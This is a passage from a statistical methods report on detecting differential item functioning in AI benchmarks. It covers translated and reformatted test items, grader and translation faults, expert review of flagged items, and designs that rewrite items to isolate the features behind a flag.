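The Mantel-Haenszel labels in chemistry also contradict the raw scores. Chatbots did worse than students on all eight items labelled as favouring chatbots, and better on all nine labelled as favouring students.

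Zeinfeld and colleagues present such reversals as an example of what DIF analysis can reveal beyond raw averages. Matching can reverse a gap only if the groups differ enough in ability. Item 6 could favour chatbots at equal ability only if they were much weaker than the students overall, but they were slightly stronger, averaging 76% against 71%. The Mantel-Haenszel labels are far more likely to be the wrong way round, which would happen if the software had treated the students as the focal group. The paper does not report such an error, so this is an inference from its tables.

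If the inference is right, the tests agree on the direction of all 20 items. Mantel-Haenszel also flagged every item that logistic regression flagged, so logistic regression was the stricter test. The researchers said they ran the placebo analysis because of the "considerable disagreement between the methods," but most of that disagreement would disappear if the inference is right.

Both tests also missed chemistry item 20, which all the chatbots and 55% of the students passed. This may be because estimates can become infinite when everyone in a group passes an item.

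### What the placebo groups left out

The 60 people in each placebo group answered independently, whereas the chatbot group consisted of 20 runs of six AI models. The placebo analysis therefore shows the tests' false-flag rate for independent test-takers, but cannot show the rate for repeated runs of the same models.

The paper does not report the correlation between runs. If it was 0.8, the chatbots provided about as much information as seven independent test-takers. The standard error of their pass rate on an item of medium difficulty would then be about 18 percentage points, so a gap of less than about 36 points could easily be due to chance. The gaps of almost 50 points on items 16 and 17 would pass this rough check, before any correction for multiple tests, but the 30-point gap on item 12, which logistic regression flagged, would fail it.

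For a better placebo, the analyst could pick six students at random and copy each one's answers 20 times. To lower the correlation between copies from 1 to 0.8, the analyst could replace about one answer in ten in each copy with the answer of another student who had the same score. If the tests then flagged half of the items, many of the original flags would be doubtful.

Among the six chatbots, the newer versions also scored much higher than the older ones, which gave the group two peaks in ability. The researchers acknowledge that this may have weakened the matching, and that the newer versions may have seen the questions in training. They checked their method on the older versions alone, which addresses the difference between generations but leaves only three models.

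### What the experts made of the flagged items

Two chemistry experts reviewed the chemistry items that logistic regression had flagged, first separately and then together. One leads the national team that analyses results from Israel's final school chemistry exam. The apparent error in the other labels does not affect their review, because they worked from the logistic regression labels, which agree with the raw scores.

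The experts explained four items that favoured the chatbots. Item 12 has a tempting wrong answer based on the common misconception that table salt consists of atoms rather than ions. Item 17 requires students to apply conservation of mass to the whole experiment instead of just the metal in it. Item 16 requires tracking concentration through several steps, and item 19 requires assigning oxidation states by rule. They concluded that chatbots do well when a problem follows formal rules and when intuition tends to mislead students.

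Four other items favoured the students. Items 6 and 7 use diagrams that follow unstated conventions, such as leaving out the water molecules in a solution. Items 14 and 15 require working out what a phrase implies. In item 15, students have to see that gas volumes measured "under the same conditions" are proportional to the numbers of molecules. Item 14 also requires a multi-step calculation.

The diagram explanation is plausible, and evaluators could test it by giving the chatbots the same information in words. The long-calculation explanation is weaker, because item 16 also has several stages but favours the chatbots. The experts knew the direction of each flag before they looked for a reason, and they did not review the unflagged items. Some of those may contain equally awkward diagrams that the chatbots handled well. A fairer test would mix flagged and unflagged items, hide the labels,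 and ask the experts to predict which items favour which group.

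## Comparing versions of the same question across languages and prompts

When the same AI models answer two versions of a benchmark, such as an original and a translation, each model is compared with itself. The usual standard errors do not apply, because both sets of answers come from the same models. A model may also have less ability in one language than in another, so comparing it with itself does not guarantee equal ability across the two versions.

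### Paired answers

Suppose 100 AI models answer one mathematics problem in English and in French:

| | Pass in French | Fail in French |
|---|---|---|
| Pass in English | 50 | 20 |
| Fail in English | 6 | 24 |

The pass rate is 70% in English and 56% in French. An analyst who treated these as separate groups of 100 would get a standard error of 6.8 percentage points for the difference (p = 0.04). The correct standard error for paired answers is 4.9 points (p = 0.004).

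Pairing helps because an AI model that knows how to solve this problem in English usually knows how to solve it in French. For the difference between two estimated difficulties, the variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat b_{F}-\hat b_{E})=\text{Var}(\hat b_{F})+\text{Var}(\hat b_{E})-2\,\text{Cov}(\hat b_{F},\hat b_{E})$$

The formula for independent groups leaves out the last term. This covariance is normally positive, according to the documentation for causalfragility-lab's *aiDIF*, an R package for checking whether AI graders treat groups of students differently. Ignoring the pairing therefore overstates the uncertainty, which makes the analyst more likely to miss real DIF than to report false DIF.

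Under the Rasch response model, the log-odds difference between the versions is $\ln(20/6) = 1.2$, with a standard error of 0.47. This calculation doesn't require a matching score, because anything about an AI model that stays the same in both versions cancels out. But the 1.2 includes any general drop in the models' performance in French. If that drop is 0.5 on a typical item, only 0.7 is DIF, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

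Pairing does not make related AI models independent. Twenty fine-tuned versions of one base model may all get an item wrong because of the same French word. And if an analyst compares ten languages with English, all ten comparisons use the same English answers. An item that looks too easy in English by chance will seem harder in every other language, so ten flags on it are much weaker evidence than ten independent flags.

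### Two benchmarks in translation

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, by Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, tests for DIF in MGSM and in Global MMLU, a translated set of MMLU questions in six subject areas. The AI models were open and instruction-tuned, with fewer than 20 billion parameters.

The researchers describe equal ability across languages as "ill-defined", because language itself affects how well an AI model performs. They therefore did not assume that the models were equally able in each language. Their procedure had four steps:

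1. Fit the Rasch response model separately in each language, and for Global MMLU separately in each subject area too. Each AI model gets a separate ability estimate every time.
2. Rank the items by difficulty in each language, and use the quarter whose ranks vary least across languages as anchors. On MGSM, this gave 63 anchors and left 187 items to test.
3. Use the anchors to put each language on the same scale as English, then calculate how far the difficulty of each remaining item shifts.
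4. Divide the shift by its standard error and flag items with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5%.

| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | 102 | 103 |
| Languages, including English | 11 | 7 |
| Items per language | 250 | 400 |
| Average share of tested items flagged | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34% to 63% | 21% to 69% |
| Average size of shift (log-odds) | 1.14 | 1.50 |

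Across both benchmarks, a flagged item's shift changes an AI model's chance of success by about 38 percentage points when the model's ability equals the item's difficulty.

Global MMLU has larger shifts than MGSM but fewer flags, probably because its difficulties are estimated less precisely. The Rasch response model's average log-loss was 0.43 on MGSM and only 0.18 on Global MMLU, so most Global MMLU results were easy to predict and therefore provide little information about an item's exact difficulty. Based on these figures, the typical standard error of a shift should be roughly 0.4 on MGSM and 0.6 on Global MMLU. Sampling error alone would then produce average shifts of about 0.3 and 0.5, much smaller than the observed ones.

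The researchers flagged an average of 31.8% of the tested items on Global MMLU, but the share was 69% in Swahili and only 21% to 27% in Spanish, French, German, Chinese and Japanese.

Differences in precision also make it hard to compare subjects. The order of difficulty was more consistent across languages in science and medicine than in other subjects, yet STEM had the highest share of flagged items (45%) and humanities the lowest (24%). Results in STEM were harder to predict, at least in English and German, so its difficulty estimates were probably more precise, which would let the test detect smaller shifts.

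### Whether the choice of anchors inflated the rates

Choosing the most stable items as anchors leaves the less stable ones to test, which raises the share of items flagged. On MGSM, 48.3% of the 187 tested items were flagged, or about 90. If none of the 63 anchors has DIF, the rate for the whole benchmark is 90 out of 250, or 36%. The same adjustment gives about 24% for Global MMLU.

Some items also look unstable only by chance, and these are more likely to end up among the tested items. With 90 flags, the Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off is a p-value of 0.05 × 90/187 = 0.024. If all 250 items were clean, about six would have p-values that low by chance, and at worst all six would be among the tested items. Selecting anchors by stability can therefore explain at most about six of the 90 flags, if the standard errors are right and the anchors set the scale correctly.

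Neither condition is certain. The standard errors treat the AI models as independent, but models from the same family may behave alike. If that similarity reduces the effective number of models from 102 to about 50, the standard errors should be 40% larger. The number of flags would then fall by roughly a third, assuming the shifts follow a bell curve. The standard errors also ignore the pairing, which tends to make them too large.

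The anchors could set the scale wrongly if they are mostly easy or mostly hard items. Suppose the anchors have an average difficulty of −2 in English, and all difficulties are spread out by 20% in Telugu. The anchors' average in Telugu is then −2.4. An analyst who corrects for this by adding 0.4 to every Telugu difficulty will make an item of difficulty 0 look 0.4 harder and an item of difficulty 2 look 0.8 harder. The researchers' rule may favour items at either end of the scale, because these have few close neighbours and so tend to keep their rank even when their difficulty changes. A plot of the anchors' difficulties would show whether this is a problem.

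Under the Rasch response model, a change in discrimination can also appear as a change in difficulty. For example, if an item of difficulty 2 has discrimination 1 in English and 1.3 in French, an AI model of average ability has log-odds of −2 in English and −2.6 in French. The item looks about 0.6 harder in French, although its difficulty has not changed. This is still DIF, but it is non-uniform. It may be common, because the correlation between items' discriminations in different languages averaged only 0.10 on MGSM. Noise does not explain this low correlation, because estimates from two halves of the pool within a language had an average correlation of 0.61.

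DIF seems common in translated items, but the exact rates are doubtful. Researchers could estimate them better by choosing anchors with half of the AI models and testing items with the other half, keeping each model family within one half. This would separate chance errors in the choice of anchors from those in the tests.

### Faults that affect every developer's models

Some of the DIF on MGSM may come from errors in the benchmark. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, tested 11 AI models and found that all of them scored 6 to 18 percentage points lower in French than in English. They traced the gap to two main faults.

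One fault was in the grader. French writers often put a dot where English writers put a comma, so an AI model might write two thousand as "2.000". The grader read the dot as a decimal point and recorded the answer as 2. The other was in the questions. In a German problem, for example, the translator had dropped "not" from a question about how many girls were not in the Girl Scouts. In another, "round to the nearest dollar" had become "round up".

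The researchers repaired the grader and then the questions. For four of the strongest AI models, the French scores changed as follows:

| AI model | Original score | Gain from repaired grader | Further gain from repaired questions | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.0% | 10.0 | 8.4 | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4% | 8.8 | 7.6 | 98.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.4% | 2.8 | 8.8 | 100.0% |
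| DeepSeek R1 | 90.8% | 0.0 | 7.6 | 98.4% |

An analyst comparing developers could have detected the grading fault, because it lowered GPT-5's score by ten points and did not change DeepSeek R1's. But the faulty questions lowered all four models' scores by about the same amount, so they would have produced almost no DIF between developers. Comparing the French version with the English one reveals both faults.

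Some of the gains from repaired questions come from the repair procedure itself, because the researchers retranslated questions that most strong models had failed and, if the models still failed, retranslated them again or reworded the original. Clearer wording also explains part of the gain, since these models' English scores rose by one to three points too. Neither effect explains the gains from the repaired grader, because no question changed.

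DIF analysis can identify only some faults of this kind. The dots affect only answers above 999 or with decimals, so those items would show DIF. In Bengali, however, Google's Gemma models often wrote their answers in Bengali numerals, which the grader could not read, and this can happen on any item. Gemma 3 27B scored 45% in Bengali, and repairing only the grader raised its score to 86%. A DIF analyst would treat most of this loss as lower ability in Bengali, so no item would stand out.

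Dhar and colleagues suggest retranslating or removing the flagged items. That would deal with mistranslations, but not with AI models' weakness in a language. After Peter and colleagues had made all their repairs, the open model GPT OSS 20B still scored 81% in Swahili, compared with almost 100% in English. The models in the DIF study were about the same size or smaller. If they are also weak in Swahili, items with more text could show DIF even in a perfect translation.

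### Separating the effects of language, item and AI model

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) estimated these effects together. It used a safety benchmark with 315 items in ten languages. An AI model passes an item by giving a safe response. The test-takers were 16 AI models, each run at up to four settings for how randomly it chooses words, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every version of every item ten times.

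Their response model, in this report's notation, gives the chance that AI model $i$ passes item $j$ in language $L$:

$$P(X_{ijL}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j[(\theta_i+\eta_{iL})-(b_j+\kappa_L+\tau_{jL})]}}$$

$\theta_i$ is the AI model's ability in English, and $\eta_{iL}$ is how much better or worse it does in language $L$ than its English ability and the language's general effect predict. $b_j$ is the item's difficulty in English, and $\kappa_L$ is the general effect of the language. $\tau_{jL}$ is the remaining shift for this item in this language, which is its DIF. In English, $\eta$, $\kappa$ and $\tau$ are all zero.

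As in any DIF analysis, the answers alone do not determine the scale. Raising $\kappa_L$ by one leaves the predictions unchanged if every $\eta_{iL}$ also rises by one, or if every $\tau_{jL}$ falls by one. To separate $\kappa_L$ from $\tau_{jL}$, the researchers used a *horseshoe prior*, which assumes that most item shifts are close to zero but a few may be large. For 40 items chosen as anchors, they used a stricter prior that kept the shifts very close to zero.

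Purification failed because it left no items that worked the same way in all ten languages. The anchors were instead the 40 items with the lowest average Lord's chi-square across comparisons of each language with English, chosen from items with pass rates between 5% and 95%.

They checked this choice by planting DIF in simulated data of the same size as the real data. The table shows what percentage of the chosen anchors actually had DIF, averaged over 300 simulations for each case:

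| Items with planted DIF | Random choice of anchors | DIF equally in both directions | DIF resembling their real estimates | All DIF in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 25% | 0.9% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| 40% | 40% | 2.4% | 17.3% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 4.2% | 27.0% | 60.4% |

The method works well when DIF is balanced, but is worse than choosing at random when half the items shift in the same direction. The column based on real estimates gives limited reassurance because, as the researchers acknowledge, those estimates depend on the same anchors they are used to check. The simulation gave the 61 configurations independent abilities. In the real data, configurations of the same AI model had nearly identical abilities, so there were closer to 16 independent test-takers.

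A check with logistic regression also gave mixed results. The median chi-square was 20 for anchors and 52 for other candidates, which suggests that the anchors have less DIF. But the corresponding increases in $R^2$ were almost equal, at 0.056 and 0.063. Both would count as moderate DIF by Jodoin and Gierl's cut-offs.

Mantel-Haenszel gave no result for about 32% of the combinations of item and language, because some ability bands were empty or had too few passes or failures. This is unsurprising, since the configurations passed between 72% and 98% of the time. The ETS categories were also of little use. Nearly every item fell into category C when the researchers classified it by the worst of its nine estimates, but the worst of nine noisy estimates will often be large even without DIF.

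Despite these difficulties, the item shifts seem to describe something real. When the researchers hid a random fifth of the results, the full response model ranked a safe result above an unsafe one 94% of the time, compared with 89% without the item shifts. But this test was easier because the data still included other settings of the same AI models. When they hid all of one developer's models, the full response model was right 83% of the time, compared with 86% for simply using each item's pass rate in the relevant language.

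### What translation quality explained

Better translations had slightly smaller item shifts, but automatic measures of translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation. Native speakers also rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and their ratings barely correlated with the shifts.

Mistranslations can badly distort particular items even when the overall correlation is low. Only 40 of the 945 translations got one of the two lowest ratings, and a fault that affects 4% of items cannot explain much of the variation across all of them. But those 40 had an average shift of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for good translations. Six of the 50 most extreme shifts came with severe mistranslations, while about two would be expected by chance.

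The result is also consistent with the larger effect of translation errors on MGSM. Strong AI models can solve nearly all of MGSM's problems, so a few bad translations cause most of their remaining failures. On a benchmark where results vary for many other reasons, the same number of errors would explain much less of the variation.

### The choice of reference language

Both studies measured DIF relative to English. If an item is unusually easy in English and equally hard in the nine other languages, its difficulty shifts in all nine when English is the reference, but only in English when Thai is the reference. Someone looking for faulty translations could easily mistake a peculiarity of the English original for errors in all nine translations.

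Zhang and colleagues refitted their response model with each of the other languages as the reference. The lists of the 100 largest shifts overlapped far more than chance would predict, but any two lists shared only about 55 entries on average. An evaluator should therefore be cautious about an item that stands out only when English is the reference.

Existing regularization methods shrink small differences towards zero but require a reference group, as Lyu, Wang and Xu (2025) point out in *Detecting Differential Item Functioning across Multiple Groups Using Group Pairwise Penalty*. Their alternative treats groups more evenly by penalizing differences between pairs of groups.

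### Thousands of prompt formats

Prompt formats raise the same problem on a larger scale. The DOVE dataset, by Habba and colleagues, contains 7,800 questions from existing benchmarks, each in many formats. The formats combine six ways to label the options, seven ways to separate them, six ways to order them, 13 wordings of the instructions, and either no worked examples or five, for a total of 6 × 7 × 6 × 13 × 2 = 6,552 possible formats.

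On HellaSwag, a set of questions about how a situation continues, one small open model scored from 1% to 99% depending on the format. The formats vary the position of the correct answer, and one order always puts it first. A strong preference for one position could therefore produce both extremes, since a model that always picks the first option scores 100% when the correct answer is first and 0% when it is last.

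*Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, the University of Washington dissertation, treats each format as a group, using five open models' answers in 6,005 of DOVE's formats. Comparing every format with a reference format would take 6,004 tests per item, so the dissertation proposes a response model called PrismEval that separates two kinds of effect. The *main effects* show how much each feature of the format matters on its own. DOVE has five features, and 29 differences from a baseline format (5 + 6 + 5 + 12 + 1) could describe their main effects for a given AI model. The *random item effects* capture shifts that depend on a particular item and a particular combination of features. Treating these as random means estimating mainly how widely they vary, with a penalty to keep the estimates stable.

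Scores depended strongly on the format, and some AI models were more sensitive to it than others. Only a small set of tasks had unusual shifts of their own, which the dissertation attributes to ambiguity in the tasks. If so, most of the change in scores comes from general effects of the format, which an ordinary DIF analysis would subtract before testing any item.

PrismEval's simulations recovered the correct values when there were enough formats. But the results cover only five AI models, so they are weak evidence of how formatting would affect others.

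Larger models can also differ from one another. *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* compares GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as graders of 153 student essays, using 27 combinations of instructions. For Gemini, the specificity of the marking criteria accounted for 57% of the variation between combinations. For GPT, the largest factor was the scoring strategy, at 35%. Averaging over models would hide such differences, so an evaluator should also report the effect of each feature on each model.

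### When the new version measures something else

Comparing one AI model's results across versions of a question shows the cause of a difference more clearly than comparing models from different developers, because the model's training and size stay the same. But translation changes several features at once, including length, vocabulary, number format and cultural references, so a difference between the French and English results shows that something in the translation matters but not which feature. Changing one feature at a time can narrow down the cause.

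The evaluator also has to decide whether the versions should measure the same construct. Difficulty in reading Telugu is spurious in a benchmark meant to measure mathematical reasoning. But if the benchmark is meant to measure how well AI models can help Telugu-speaking students with mathematics, reading Telugu is part of the construct, and subtracting the general effect of the language would remove some of what the benchmark should measure.

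Some questions lose their original purpose in translation. A question about which English words rhyme tests knowledge of sounds, but a literal French translation might contain no rhyme. Allalouf and others (1999), cited by Dhar and colleagues, studied translated verbal items in aptitude tests and traced DIF to changes in linguistic difficulty, format and cultural familiarity. A word puzzle that becomes easier because its French words are more common may still be a good French item, but it no longer measures the same level of verbal skill.

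An accurate translation can also have different implications in another culture. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers to review 30 items with perfect translation ratings and extreme shifts. For 12 of them, the reviewers thought that a concept was foreign to the target culture or that the request came across differently. This explanation is plausible but weakly supported, because the reviewers did not judge items with small shifts, where cultural differences might be just as common.

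Changes of format can also alter the construct. Adding five worked examples to a prompt may clarify what kind of answer the evaluator wants, but it also lets an AI model learn a method from them. If the benchmark is meant to measure what models can do without help, the version with examples measures a different ability. A difference in results after moving the correct answer from A to C is much stronger evidence of a spurious feature, because the move doesn't change the knowledge and reasoning that most questions require.

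## Explaining a flagged item and deciding what to do with it

A flag shows that an item works differently for two groups of AI models, but not why. Take an invented mathematics benchmark of 200 items, some of which favour developer X's models over equally able models from developer Y. Most of those items contain LaTeX. Most are also about matrices, which are awkward to write in plain text. X's models might read LaTeX better, or they might know more linear algebra. The table gives the number of items of each kind and their average DIF in favour of X, in log-odds:

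| Subject | In LaTeX | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices | 16 items, +0.5 | 4 items, +0.4 |
| Everything else | 24 items, +0.1 | 156 items, 0 |

Within either subject, LaTeX helps X's models by 0.1. Comparing all 40 LaTeX items with the 160 plain ones gives 0.25 because that difference also includes the effect of matrices, which belong in a mathematics benchmark.

### Secondary abilities, intended and unintended

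Roussos and Stout (1996), in *A multidimensionality-based DIF analysis paradigm*, distinguish two kinds of secondary ability that can cause DIF. An *auxiliary* ability is one the test's designers intended to measure, and DIF from it is benign. A *nuisance* ability is one they did not intend to measure, and DIF from it is adverse. In the example, linear algebra is auxiliary and reading LaTeX is a nuisance.

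The response matrix cannot show whether the feature behind a flag is spurious or part of the construct, so the evaluator needs a definition of the construct, preferably one written before anyone saw the flags. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends stating what a benchmark is and is not intended to measure, then listing the sub-domains it should cover.

Even a careful definition can fail to settle whether a feature is auxiliary or a nuisance. The lab's worked example is a summarization benchmark, and it defines summarization as producing concise, accurate and coherent summaries that keep the key information. The source documents come from news, science, law, medicine and conversation. The lab advises flagging items on which specialist vocabulary gives some AI models an irrelevant advantage. But the designers chose legal and medical documents deliberately, and a model can hardly summarize a court judgment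 without understanding legal terms. The definition needs another sentence to classify that vocabulary as auxiliary or a nuisance.

Whether a flagged item is sound also depends on the claim the score is meant to support, which Salaudeen and colleagues recommend stating first. For example, if a developer claims only that its AI model accurately answers questions from a particular LaTeX textbook, reading LaTeX is part of the task and the flagged items are sound, but the same items are a problem if the developer claims that the model reasons well about mathematics.

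### What 42,180 school test items revealed

Testers have often struggled to explain DIF in human exams. In the largest attempt described here, Maeda and Lu used 42,180 English and mathematics items that American students in grades 3 to 11 answered between 2013 and 2023. The item writers had followed guidelines for avoiding bias, and only 6% of the items had DIF between boys and girls of at least 1 on the ETS delta scale or the equivalent for partial-credit items.

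The researchers trained DeBERTa, a language model suited to classifying text, to predict from an item's wording how likely it was to favour either group. They tested it on about a tenth of the items, which they had kept out of training. To find the words behind each prediction, they used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the parts of the input. Retraining the model from a different random starting point gave noticeably different word scores (a correlation of 0.60), so they averaged two versions.

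The following table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in DIF that the wording predicted. Some of that variation is sampling error, which no method could predict, so the last column gives a rough upper limit on $R^2$, calculated from the study's average standard errors.

| Groups compared | $R^2$ | Rough upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Female and male | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Asian and White | 0.20 | 0.59 |
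| Hispanic and White | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Poorer and better-off | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Black and White | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| With and without disabilities | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| English learners and others | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| Native American and White | 0.04 | About 0 |

The low figure for Native American students probably reflects small samples, since an average of only 166 of them answered each item. The figure for English learners is more surprising, since the wording predicted almost none of their DIF even though it was the largest and among the most precisely measured. This is possibly because the researchers had to leave out the reading and listening passages that accompanied 37% of the items, and difficult English in those passages could well cause DIF.

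Many of the words linked to DIF named topics that the tests were designed to cover. "Narrator", "summarize" and "evidence" were linked to DIF favouring girls, and "growth", "decay" and "rounded" to DIF favouring boys. Maeda and Lu suggest that girls may write better than boys with the same total score. Writing items would then favour girls and the other items would slightly favour boys, but only the writing items would be flagged because there are fewer of them. They think such intended sub-domains may explain why reviews of flagged items are so often inconclusive.

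Some other words were harder to explain. "A" and "two" look like noise. The names John, Karen and Aaron tended to favour White students. This may be because White students were more familiar with the names, which isn't part of English or mathematics, but the names might also just be common in a certain kind of word problem. One item that mentioned dog walks favoured students without disabilities, and the researchers suggest this is because some students with disabilities cannot walk a dog. This explanation is a guess, and it is easy to make similar guesses about almost any item.

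The researchers based their conclusion about sub-domains on their own reading of the word lists, and the links are only correlations. As they point out, deleting "read the following story" from an item might not reduce its DIF if one group is better at reading stories. They found that masking an influential word changed the language model's prediction by about the expected amount, but the students never saw the altered items, so this check tests only the model.

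Many flagged items are likely to reflect a topic that belongs in the benchmark. To find out which do, an AI evaluator can start with expert review, then test groups of items that share a feature, fit a response model that includes the feature, and finally rewrite the items.

### Reviewing items without the labels

Unlike the experts in the Weizmann study, reviewers should not know which items are flagged or which group each one favours.

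Suppose reviewers receive ten flagged items mixed with ten unflagged ones of similar difficulty, and must pick the ten they think favour X's models. By guessing, they would find five flagged items on average and eight or more only about 1% of the time, so eight would be good evidence that they had recognized something real. Seven would be much weaker evidence, because guessing produces seven or more about 9% of the time. The reviewers should also write down the feature behind each choice, to give the evaluator hypotheses to test.

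The unflagged items show how common a feature is. If eight of the ten flagged items contain LaTeX and seven of the ten unflagged ones do too, the difference is little evidence that LaTeX explains the flags.

Different people should judge whether each feature belongs to the construct, without knowing which developer it helps. Otherwise a developer's staff may be tempted to call a feature irrelevant when it hurts their own models and essential when it helps them.

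### Testing a bundle

A *bundle* is a set of items that share a suspected feature. Roussos and Stout recommend testing bundles to gain statistical power, as in the earlier use of SIBTEST on sets of items.

In the example, the evaluator can match on the 156 plain items that are not about matrices, then use SIBTEST on the other three cells of the table. With 50 unrelated AI models from each developer and pass rates near 50%, the expected results are:

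| Bundle | Items | X's expected lead, in items passed | Standard error | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX, matrices | 16 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 4.9 |
| LaTeX, other subjects | 24 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Plain words, matrices | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

An evaluator who tested only the matrix items in LaTeX would get a very strong result that fits either explanation. The other two bundles separate LaTeX from matrices: LaTeX has no clear effect in items on other subjects, while the matrix items in plain words show a borderline significant effect even though there are only four. If the benchmark had no matrix items in plain words, the evaluator would have to write some.

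### Adding the features to the response model

A response model can estimate the effects of both features from all the items together:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\theta_i-b_j+\beta_1x_jg_i+\beta_2m_jg_i+u_jg_i$$

Here $x_j$ is 1 if item $j$ contains LaTeX, $m_j$ is 1 if it is about matrices, and $g_i$ is 1 for X's models. Each is 0 otherwise. The term $u_j$ is the DIF on item $j$ that neither feature explains. The analyst assumes that $u_j$ averages zero, which puts the two developers on one scale.

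In the example, $\beta_1$ is 0.1, so among items on the same subject, X's lead over equally able models from Y is 0.1 larger for items in LaTeX. Near even odds, that is about 2.5 percentage points. $\beta_2$ is 0.4, or about 10 points. If the analyst left out the matrix term, $\beta_1$ would rise to 0.25 because it would absorb part of the effect of the subject.

With 50 unrelated AI models per developer, the standard error would be about 0.08 for $\beta_1$ and 0.11 for $\beta_2$, so the data would support an effect of matrices but not of LaTeX. These figures assume that $u_j$ is zero for every item. If $u_j$ varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of $\beta_1$ rises to about 0.13, so an analyst who leaves $u_j$ out will be too confident. Including it also shows how much of the DIF remains unexplained, which is often the more interesting result.

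*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* gives a real example of a feature that distinguishes otherwise similar AI models. Two variants of Mistral 7B correctly answered 109 and 113 of 250 questions about humorous edits to names, but which variant did better depended on whether the correct answer was A or C. When the researchers added further terms to their response model, its map grouped items less strongly by the letter of the correct answer. The AI models still had distinct profiles, so the added terms explained only part of the differences between them.

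LaTeX items might also be longer, come from older textbooks or require more steps. The analyst can add a term for each of these differences, but not for one that nobody has thought of.

### Rewriting the items

The evaluator can avoid much of this problem by changing the feature instead of comparing items that already differ in it. Let $L_{jX}(1)$ be the log-odds that X's models pass item $j$ when it contains LaTeX, and $L_{jX}(0)$ the log-odds when it does not, with the same notation for Y. The effect of LaTeX on the item's DIF is

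$$\big[L_{jX}(1)-L_{jX}(0)\big]-\big[L_{jY}(1)-L_{jY}(0)\big]$$

As in the earlier example of answer position and chemistry, every term refers to the same problem, so if X's lead shrinks when the LaTeX is removed, the problem's subject matter cannot be the reason. A correlation across items compares different problems, which may also differ in length and in many other ways.

Here is what might happen to the 16 matrix items in LaTeX when the evaluator rewrites them in plain words:

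| Version | X's models pass | Y's models pass | X's lead in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX | 62% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Plain words, if LaTeX caused the whole lead | 65% | 65% | 0 |
| Plain words, if LaTeX caused only 0.1 of it | 65% | 55% | 0.4 |

In both cases the plain version is easier for everyone. Only the change in the lead shows how much LaTeX contributed to the DIF.

Rewriting items gives an estimate that doesn't depend on the analyst having thought of every other difference between LaTeX and plain items. This estimate is not necessarily more precise than the response model's. With 50 unrelated models per developer, rewriting all 40 LaTeX items would give a standard error of at most about 0.09, close to the response model's 0.08 for $\beta_1$.

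Testers have used this approach for decades. *Exploration of Causes of Bias in Test Items* (Scheuneman, 1985; also published in a journal as *An Experimental, Exploratory Study of Causes of Bias in Test Items*, 1987) tested 16 hypotheses about DIF between Black and White people taking the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), an American test for admission to postgraduate study. Each hypothesis usually had five or six pairs of items. One item in each pair contained the suspected element, which was missing or altered in the other. The testers handed out the versions in rotation so that the groups receiving them would be similar on average.

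For ten of the 16 hypotheses, the change affected Black and White test-takers differently. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 16 tests at the 5% level, so at least some of these elements probably did cause DIF. But the effects were complicated enough to suggest that uncontrolled factors were also involved. Each hypothesis had only five or six pairs, so a peculiarity of one pair could easily affect the result. AI evaluators can test many more pairs, which would reduce this problem.

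Schmitt, Holland and Dorans (1992), in *Evaluating Hypotheses About Differential Item Functioning*, combine the two kinds of study by using existing items to find hypotheses, then testing them on specially written items assigned to people at random. Random assignment lets them treat the result as the effect of the change and estimate its size by standardization or logistic regression.

An AI model, unlike a person, can answer both versions of a problem without remembering the first. But the two versions always differ in more than the feature under test, so the evaluator still has those other differences to randomize.

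Wording alone can change whether a model answers an item correctly. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares repeated answers to one wording with answers to several equivalent wordings. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Answers to different wordings also disagreed more often in ten of the other 11 combinations of AI model and benchmark.

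An evaluator who compares an original LaTeX item with a new plain version is therefore testing two changes, the notation and the rewording. X's models might also have memorized the original. It is better to write two new drafts of each problem and randomly choose which one gets the LaTeX. On average, the LaTeX drafts will then differ from the plain ones only in notation. Running each draft several times shows how much the answers vary when the draft stays the same.

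Rewriting can also alter the problem. For example, $\frac{a}{b+c}$ might be written in words as "a divided by b plus c", which is ambiguous. *RePro* (2026) rewrites mathematics problems and verifies the new versions by proof. It found that many AI models did worse on the rewritten problems but some did better, and it checked whether changes in length, numbers or solution complexity could explain the changes in accuracy. Checking these differences is sensible, but correlating them with accuracy again relies on having listed the right ones.

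Other studies rely more on the program that does the rewriting. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each benchmark question, with instructions to preserve the meaning. It kept the answer options in their original order, so option order cannot explain the changes in accuracy. However, a program may still change the meaning despite such instructions. For a DIF study, someone should solve both versions of at least a sample of items and confirm that they have the same answer and need the same reasoning.

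Rewriting can show that LaTeX causes part of X's lead, but not that LaTeX is spurious. If an evaluator also replaced the matrices with ordinary equations, the lead might shrink even more. That would show that matrices cause DIF, but they would still belong in the benchmark.

### How much the total score changes

A real spurious feature may hardly affect the total. If item $j$ favours X's models by $\delta_j$ in log-odds, and an equally able model from Y has a chance $P_j$ of passing it, the DIF changes the average score on an $n$-item benchmark by about

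$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \delta_jP_j(1-P_j)$$

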